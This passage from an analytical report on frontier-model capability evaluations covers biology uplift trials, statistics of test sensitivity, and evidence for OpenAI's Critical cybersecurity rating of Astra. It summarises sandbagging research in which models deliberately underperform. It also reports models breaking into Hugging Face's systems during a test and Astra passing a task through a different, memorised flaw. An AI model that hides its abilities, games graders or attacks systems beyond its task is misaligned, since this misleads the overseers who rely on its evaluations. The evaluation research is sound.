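To estimate a test's sensitivity, a developer could pick a lower level of ability that everyone agrees current models have passed, and check how reliably the same kind of test detects it. This would expose a test that misses obvious abilities, but it wouldn't show that the test still works at the real threshold, where the tasks are harder and good elicitation matters more.

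Developers can also train models to have a known but hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could unlock the models, so they knew how much ability a perfect test would reveal. Training on a few good example answers often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training was less reliable without good examples, which may be hard to write when a model is more capable than the people testing it.

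Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried something similar as a blind exercise. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three of the other models. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a correct example restored the underperformers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. A capability test doesn't need to tell them apart, as long as it measures the restored performance.

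These exercises are too small to estimate the sensitivity needed for Bayes' rule, and are better suited to finding out whether a particular elicitation method works at all. The paper acknowledges that its own set of ten models, five of them from a practice round, is too small for such an estimate. It also warns that an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to elicit than one a model conceals for its own reasons.

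A more practical use of specially trained models may be to create false alarms on purpose. A developer could train an old model on the answers to its screening test, so that the model passes without having the dangerous ability, and then put it through the confirming study. If the study finds no dangerous ability, leaked answers to the screen are unlikely to cause a false alarm at both stages. The developer could repeat this with a model that refuses every question, or one that has learned to exploit the grader. This would reveal only the shared flaws that someone had thought to try, but finding even one could matter, since a single shared flaw lowered the figure in the example above from 90% to 47%.

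## Biology: when test scores and human trials point different ways

A laboratory trial with human participants is a good check on a written test because the two methods are so different that they should share few flaws. In biology, they have given conflicting results. AI models now do far better than virologists on written questions about failed experiments, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI help were no more likely to finish the work than novices who had only the internet.

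### The Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI and Anthropic both screen their models with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions from SecureBio about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question describes an experiment, sometimes with an image, and lists several statements about it. In OpenAI's version, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. Even four statements allow 16 possible selections, so guessing rarely works.

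OpenAI reports that 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. It set its indicative threshold at 31%, an estimate of the virologists' 80th percentile. Astra's score of 55.78% is about two and a half times the virologists' average.

Anthropic treats a score of 22.1% as notable, so a model that scored 25% would cross its threshold but not OpenAI's. This difference doesn't matter for the newest models. Anthropic reports 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and 56% for its successor, Mythos 5 (June). Astra's score in September was almost the same. Scores may be approaching the test's ceiling, or these models may be about equally good at virology.

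Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests for High, but OpenAI says further laboratory trials may change its precautionary rating. OpenAI has good reason to leave the question open. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that experts write the questions on such tests in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer, and carry out good advice by hand.

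### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

By early 2025, written tests were becoming less useful for ruling out dangerous biological capabilities in leading models. METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of the later laboratory trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 that spring, it also ran a small uplift trial, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Institute listed no such trial for six other developers.

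Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list a 2.53-times uplift for Opus 4 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The trial had so few participants that one or two strong planners could have shifted a group's average a long way. It also ended with written plans, which nobody tried to carry out.

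Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 provided enough uplift to require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The release rules at that level dealt mainly with people of modest resources and expertise who might seek chemical or biological weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed if it could not rule that out. It therefore released Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous content, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

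Anthropic could have waited for better evidence, but a laboratory trial would have delayed the release by months. It could also have released the model with weaker safeguards and hoped that the trial came out well. Using stronger safeguards that might prove unnecessary seems clearly better than that, especially since they turned out to be affordable. The best confirming study began the following month and used Opus 4 among other models.

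### Active Site's laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. Earlier hands-on trials were short or had at most ten participants.

Active Site advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and paid them by the hour. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before learning which group they were in.

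An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the comparison group. If participants had chosen their own group, the most enthusiastic might have picked the AI group, and nobody could have separated the effect of their enthusiasm from the effect of the models.

Participants attempted five tasks as a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring liquids accurately to producing a virus that does not cause disease. The organisers supplied a laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods and find the right materials in a long inventory. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could try each task as often as they liked.

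The comparison group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but the organisers blocked AI tools. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off.

Active Site decided in advance that its main outcome would be whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. The analysis counted all 153 people in their original groups, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions, because leaving them out could have biased the comparison.

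During the study, the researchers replaced the planned significance test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and lowered the standard for success on one task to match what their own staff could achieve. They made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour a particular result.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the comparison group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI help either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

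The models did seem to help with some steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the comparison group, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Active Site didn't correct for testing four separate tasks because it considered each a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, which the second result would not have met.

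The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who fail an early step of a task never reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers built that model after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is better treated as a sensible estimate than as a test that the trial passed or failed.

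### How many participants it takes to detect a doubling

The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.645 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with it, and p is the average of the two. As in the earlier calculation for ProtocolQA, 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The table applies the formula to cases where AI doubles the success rate.

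| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 899 | 1,798 |
| 5% | 10% | 343 | 686 |
| 6.6% (Active Site's comparison group) | 13.2% | 253 | 506 |
| 10% | 20% | 157 | 314 |
| 20% | 40% | 64 | 128 |

The tasks were much harder for novices than Active Site's pilot tests had suggested. It had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, at which 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. Outside experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

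At the comparison group's actual success rate, the trial would have needed more than three times as many people to detect a doubling reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With five successes in the comparison group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result.

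The trial is still some evidence against a doubling of the success rate. Nine people completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group is 25%. If AI doubled the success rate, about two-thirds of the successes should have come from that group, and the chance of exactly four falls to 10%, for a likelihood ratio of about 0.42. Someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial should now give the doubling about a 29% chance. For a tripling, the same calculation gives 14%.

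Larger trials are expensive, but a frontier developer could afford them. METR puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 506 people would cost about $6.3 million. METR thinks the need for skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work.

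Choosing an easier outcome would also help. If 20% of the comparison group could reach it, 64 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. But success at an easier task is weaker evidence of whether a novice could complete the dangerous one.

### Trials that end with a written plan

Trials are much quicker when participants only have to answer questions or write something. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares Active Site's result with a computer-based study that had eight sets of tasks. In that study, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but none of the tasks needed laboratory skills.

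Anthropic's trial for Mythos Preview falls between the two. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. But Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview therefore helped, but the results fell well short of the indicative threshold, even though it had scored far above the expert average on the VCT.

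The participants were more skilled than the novices the capability threshold describes. This makes the failures more reassuring, since novices would probably have done worse with the same model. It also means the improvement over the internet-only group doesn't show how much a novice would gain.

Small groups make comparisons between models unreliable too. Ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while ten in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the earlier participants also had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours. A trial with groups of 12 and six has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is a very large effect.

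To test Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. All their plans for a catastrophic attack had critical gaps. A separate exercise on protecting crops from disease was more worrying. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, worked for 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the teams without a specialist beat all three that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without it would take the top two places one time in five, so the ranking is consistent with Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to establish this, and there was no team working without AI for comparison.

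Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tried to make such trials easier to interpret by setting the criteria in advance. They divided non-experts into three groups. One planned an attack without AI, another used AI from the start, and the third planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although AI-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions in other areas. Because nobody revised a plan without AI, some of the improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time.

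| Trial | Participants | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, attack planning (2025) | Groups of 8–10 | Up to 2 days | Uplift of 2.53 times |
| Active Site, laboratory work (2025) | 77 with AI, 76 without | 8 weeks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virus protocol (2026) | 12 with AI, 6 without | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 critical failures on average with AI; fewer than 1.8 would have been notable |
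| Claude Mythos 5, attack scenarios (2026) | 5 teams of 3, all with AI | Not stated | No plan without critical gaps |

None of the four trials had enough people to detect a rise in success rate from 5% to 10%, which requires 343 people per group. A trial that grades the quality of plans needs fewer people than one that counts rare successes, but a better plan may still fail.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

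Active Site's paper is dated 18 February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Six days later, when it announced its new policy, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial and still found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

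Anthropic could deal with the ambiguity internally by keeping the safeguards. But it had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that "we cannot rule it out" made a weak case. Treating doubt as a crossing keeps the protection in place, but it doesn't show anyone outside the company whether the danger has arrived.

The delay also makes it hard to say which model the trial tested. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Active Site gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they came out, so the result applies to a changing mix of models, most of which were out of date by February.

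Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason to think that newer models would have helped more. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they studied the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before the lab work, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that a lack of laboratory skill had stopped most of the others.

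The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and that a few had used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%, rather than 21%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

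Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. METR points out that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. An attacker who learned to use the models well could therefore gain more than these novices did.

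Unlike a real attacker, participants had a ready-made laboratory and never had to join the separate tasks into one process. Both groups had these advantages, which therefore affect the success rates more directly than the difference between the groups.

To address the delay, METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, separately from any particular release, and using them to check what scores on the quick tests mean. Each trial could cover several models, since adding one takes little extra work once the participants are in place. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights. METR also wants developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers can take months to develop.

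Even an ambiguous trial can narrow disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw Active Site's results and each other's estimates. The forecasters also gave researchers a specific result to look for in a future repeat of the trial. They judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if the repeat found a fivefold uplift.

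No one seems to have reported results from a repeat trial with 2026 models by early December. OpenAI's rating of Astra as High in biology therefore still rests on written tests, expert red-teaming and laboratory studies of earlier models.

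## Cybersecurity: how OpenAI's Astra came to be rated Critical

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity has firmer support. Testers can let a model attack real software and find out within hours or days whether the attack works, without recruiting 500 novices. The disagreements are about how well protected the targets were and whether Astra broke enough of them.

### From alarm to rating

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

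OpenAI responded to the warning before it knew whether the warning was correct. It paused some work on Astra and began to add isolated test environments, restrict network access and better protect model weights. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and testing, and could trigger a security response.

OpenAI had already paused part of Astra's training for a different reason. In July, models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements, and restarted a large one on 28 August. A model can evidently do real damage without a Critical rating, since none of the models in the breach had one.

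On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card describing the tests.

### Two ways to reach Critical

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about) and turn them into working exploits of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.

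The other condition is that the model, given only a general goal, can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. This condition doesn't mention "many" systems, or real ones. But an exploit for a single program may not be enough to meet it, since a whole attack usually involves getting into a network, moving between machines and reaching something valuable.

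OpenAI didn't specify which condition Astra had met when it announced the rating. It said Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This is close to the breadth condition but slightly looser, because it doesn't describe the systems as critical, and a model that nobody guides at each step might still get occasional help.

### Benchmarks built on known flaws

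ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%, uses 41 published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, the later fix and a short description of the bug, and must then build an attack. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw. It awarded full marks if the model managed to run code of its choice on the target in any attempt, and partial credit for partial progress.

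Astra succeeded 41 times in a row, which puts the 95% lower limit on its success rate at about 93%, so luck explains little of the score. Memorized flaws are a more serious problem. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different published flaw that it recalled from training. This still earns full marks because the scoring rule doesn't check which flaw the attack used.

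Even without the leak, a perfect score could not have established that Astra met the breadth condition, because ExploitBench shows the model where the flaw is. The benchmark was more useful for ruling the capability out, since a model that couldn't exploit a flaw when shown the repair would be unlikely to exploit one it had to find itself.

The replacement set used 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, which largely addresses the concern that Astra had memorized them. Astra outperformed Sol on this set with far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. For the breadth condition, the zero-days matter more than the intended tasks because no training data could have contained them. But all 20 tasks concern one engine, so they are very weak evidence of how many different systems Astra could break.

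OpenAI's other automated tests cover more kinds of software. ExploitGym has 869 challenges: 502 involve ordinary programs, 181 V8 and 186 the Linux kernel. Its grading is stricter than ExploitBench's because an AI judge has to confirm that the attack used the intended flaw. Astra outperformed Sol here too, but ExploitGym also supplies the flaws, so the model doesn't have to find them.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. With four attempts at each program, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and Sol solved 68.7%. This skill matters because the makers of many important systems keep their source code secret. Most of OpenAI's other tests, by contrast, give the model the source code.

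Sandbox Bench comes closest to meeting the breadth condition, because all but one of the vulnerabilities involved were zero-days. Astra's ten successes were against four of the five runtimes (software that runs other programs), five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three network proxies. Sol's only success was against a runtime. However, OpenAI says that runtimes like these sit inside containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines, so a real attacker would face further barriers.

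### Two attacks on real software

For the confirming study, OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task in parallel. The experts could check results and stop anything unsafe, but they were not allowed to offer knowledge or ideas. Nor could they direct the research and keep Astra away from dead ends, as a human expert normally would.

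In the browser test, Astra found several zero-days and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. The first version took 29 hours, and adapting it from the less protected build to the official release took another 12. A person gave Astra a second instruction for the adaptation, but it set a new target without advising how to reach it, so it seems a minor departure from "without human intervention".

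The operating-system attack took less than 12 hours. It gave full control of the machine to someone who already had an ordinary user account, so it would not get an outsider in on its own. It meets the breadth condition, which requires working exploits, but it is only one step in a whole attack. OpenAI's 1 September announcement says Astra combined several vulnerabilities, while the system card mentions only one in the finished exploit, but the result is the same.

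These attacks used flaws nobody knew about, so leaked answers can't explain their success. A faulty grader is also an unlikely explanation when experts can watch the attack work on an official release. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, so people outside the company can check them.

Two omissions make the tests harder to interpret. OpenAI reports no attempt by Sol under the same conditions. If Sol could also break the browser with 41 hours and 64 subagents, either the test would not separate a Critical model from a High one, or Sol's rating would be wrong. OpenAI also doesn't say how many targets the experts tried, and two successes from two targets would be much more impressive than two from twenty.

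### Irregular's 226 challenges

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws or routes. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by how hard the company expected each challenge to be.

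| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't match the results very well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and apart from Elite, Sol did worst on Easy ones. The Elite challenges probably are harder, though. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its chance of solving each one were 39%, as it was for Hard challenges.

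Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges, but by the bound worked out earlier for runs of failures, its success rate could still be as high as about 35%. The result is therefore decent evidence that Astra can't solve most Elite challenges, but only weak evidence that it can't solve any. Someone who believed before the test that Astra could break a fifth of such targets would have little reason to change their mind, because a model with that success rate would fail all seven 21% of the time.

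Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems more awkward for OpenAI because its own experts had watched Astra break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". In one of Irregular's examples, Astra took over part of a common browser, but the test ran without the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack. Irregular rightly didn't count this as a complete compromise. In OpenAI's test, Astra's browser attack did escape the sandbox.

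The conditions also differed. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access and ran a large team of subagents. Irregular's report gives no time limit or computing budget. If Irregular's runs were shorter than OpenAI's 41 hours, Astra may have failed on targets it would have broken with more time.

Irregular also doesn't say how many of the 226 targets were fully hardened. If only the seven Elite targets were, the upper limit on Astra's success rate against fully hardened targets is the same 35%. If only two targets were, the limit is 78%, which rules out very little.

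Irregular's results don't contradict OpenAI's two attacks, because a failure in one set-up doesn't cancel a verified success in another when the question is whether the model can do something at all. The results do count against the stronger claim that Astra can routinely break hardened systems, and they are some evidence against the "many" in OpenAI's threshold. Irregular didn't judge Astra against that threshold. It concluded that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk" to real systems, based on successes such as finding a flaw in the latest release of a popular database that let an attacker run commands on the server.

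Irregular's tests of longer operations are more relevant to the whole-attack condition. On the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where a model has to plan an operation and recover from setbacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. But Irregular doesn't describe the scenarios' targets as hardened, so in September there was little published evidence that Astra could carry out a whole attack on a hardened network.

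### The UK's hardened network

Better evidence came three months later, on 1 December, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the institute's hardest cybersecurity test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI's earlier simulations contained a route for the model to discover, but nobody had deliberately planted one in Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself.

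*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no passwords for it, and received only its objective, which was to obtain the credentials of the research section's main administrator.

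| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI's September rating was for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped that model's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Counting that run as a failure would still leave a very high success rate of 11 out of 12. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was much quicker. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

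If the institute had stopped each run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes would have been failures. A developer using that time limit might have recorded a success rate below 50% for a model that succeeded every time it was allowed to finish. Cybersecurity tests are cheap to repeat compared with those in biology, where one laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, although the network took five months to design, build and secure.

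Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier simulation, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, AISI reports. Seven months later, two models could reliably get through a much better protected network.

The 11 successes put the 95% lower limit on GPT-6 Astra's success rate at 76%, but only for this network. The 11 runs count as a single task when estimating what share of other networks the model could break, and one success on one task is compatible with a rate as low as 5%. To narrow that range, the institute would need to build several different hardened networks, and each would take five months.

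### What made the network easier

Both Astra models had their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

The biggest limitation is that the network had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI to respond to an intrusion. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed, a real security team would have had almost two days to notice something wrong, but it would have had much less time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

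A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems from their starting machine, without first breaking into the computers exposed to the outside. An attack that skips that step isn't quite end to end, and the institute would need to rerun the test with the router fixed to learn how much this mattered. The error is unlikely to explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, assuming Sol faced the same network.

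Other caveats are harder to weigh. The institute turned off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations rely on cloud services, which might have made the attack harder. But the network also had no real users, who are often careless in ways that make an attack easier, and none of the old, neglected equipment that builds up in real companies and often has the same effect.

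Even with these caveats, Zero Energy fits the whole-attack condition better than anything OpenAI published in September. The models' goal was more specific than "a high level desired goal" might suggest, but they had to devise the entire strategy themselves. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. The institute believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

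### Whether two systems are "many"

The tests differ in which parts of the breadth condition they cover.

| Test | Did Astra exploit zero-days? | How well protected was the target? | Targets broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and the newer V8 flaws | Two, besides the flaws supplied | A browser engine, without the rest of the browser | 1 engine |
| Sandbox Bench | Yes, in nearly every case | A first layer of defence only | 10 |
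| OpenAI's expert-supervised attacks | Yes | An official browser release and a hardened operating system | 2 |
| FrontierCyber | In some cases | Real products, none of them fully hardened | 86 challenges |
| Zero Energy | Not clear, but no one had planted a route | A hardened network with no active defenders | 1 simulated network |

The published evidence of zero-day attacks on real, hardened systems covers two targets, which isn't "many" in the ordinary sense. But the condition is about how many systems a model could break, and testers will only ever see it attack a few of them.

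Suppose there are 50 hardened critical systems in the world (an invented number) and OpenAI's experts picked their targets from them at random. If they tried two and Astra broke both, the 95% lower limit on its success rate is 22%, or 11 of the 50 systems, which most people would probably call many. If they tried ten and Astra broke two, the lower limit is under 4%, or about two systems. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many targets the experts tried, and OpenAI could easily publish that number without helping attackers.

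OpenAI almost certainly did not choose its targets at random. It needed software that it could run in a laboratory and that had source code available, and such software may be easier for a model to attack. But skilled people have spent years looking for flaws in popular browsers and operating systems, so a model that finds new ones there can probably find them in less scrutinised systems too. The ten successes on Sandbox Bench, and Irregular's examples from databases and mobile phones, make it unlikely that Astra's skill is limited to one or two products.

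It is also unclear what counts as a "critical" system. OpenAI plans for disasters including a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a major intrusion into international finance. The browser and operating-system tests are directly relevant to the self-spreading attack but much less informative about industrial or financial systems, which may use unusual equipment and have staff watching for intruders.

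Judging by the evidence public in September, Astra had probably met the breadth condition, but someone who read "many" strictly could reasonably have called this unproven. The rating doesn't depend on settling that, because meeting either condition is enough. Since December, the stronger case for the rating has been that Astra can carry out whole attacks, and most of the evidence for this came from an outside body with no stake in the model's release. OpenAI was right not to wait for that evidence, because waiting until December would have meant releasing Astra with weaker safeguards or holding it back for another three months.

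The main remaining doubt is how well Astra would do against active defenders. The closest any of these tests comes to measuring this is the evasion category in Irregular's smaller challenges. Astra succeeded there 52% of the time and Sol 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at finding flaws and attacking networks. If hardened organisations stop attackers mainly by noticing them, Astra may be a smaller advance over Sol than the Zero Energy results suggest.

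## What to do when early and later results disagree

OpenAI's experts watched Astra break a hardened browser, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both results can be right, because the two companies gave the model different tools and targets. When results conflict, a developer has to find out whether one was wrong or they measured different things, and decide which safeguards to use until it knows.

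### Finding the cause

Suppose a model passes a screening test and then does badly in the confirming study. The screen may have raised a false alarm, for instance because the answers had leaked. The study may have missed a real ability because it had too few participants or they used the model badly. Or the model may have the knowledge the screen tests for, but causing harm takes more than that knowledge.

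The easiest next step is to repeat the screen with fresh questions and a helpful-only model. If the score drops sharply, the early result was probably a false alarm. If the score holds up, the developer should check that the later study can detect the ability by running it on a model or a skilled person known to have it. If the study passes that check, the developer can look for the step where the attempts failed, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for Active Site's trial.

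A negative screen followed by a positive study is more urgent than the reverse, since the developer may already have released the model. The developer should first confirm the success by having the model repeat it from a clean start with no human help. It should then rerun the original screen with the set-up that produced the success. A much higher score would mean that the first round of elicitation was too weak, and the developer would need to retest every other model it cleared with the weaker set-up. If the score stays low, the screen doesn't measure the ability that matters. If the two tests used different checkpoints, the developer should also run the study on the older one, in case the model has improved.

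Two checkpoints of the same model can get different verdicts by luck, or because later training changed what the model can do or how often it refuses. Evaluators can usually tell which by giving both checkpoints the same questions several times, using versions without refusal training if possible. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a method that needs less testing. Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on a version slightly earlier than the one it released. It then compared the two versions on general measures of capability, found no material change, and ran only limited extra tests on the final version. This is reasonable for a small update, but a general benchmark could miss an improvement in one dangerous skill. If the checkpoints do differ in capability, the company should base its security for stored weights on the stronger one, even if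 customers will only use the weaker one.

A developer and an outside tester usually use different set-ups and different tasks. To find out which difference caused the disagreement, each can run the other's tasks with its own set-up. If the developer's set-up does better on both sets of tasks, the outsider's elicitation was too weak. If both set-ups do well on one set and badly on the other, the disagreement is about which tasks better represent the threshold. For Astra, OpenAI would give the model 64 subagents and 41 hours on Irregular's seven Elite challenges, and Irregular would try OpenAI's browser target under its own conditions.

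### A rule for acting under doubt

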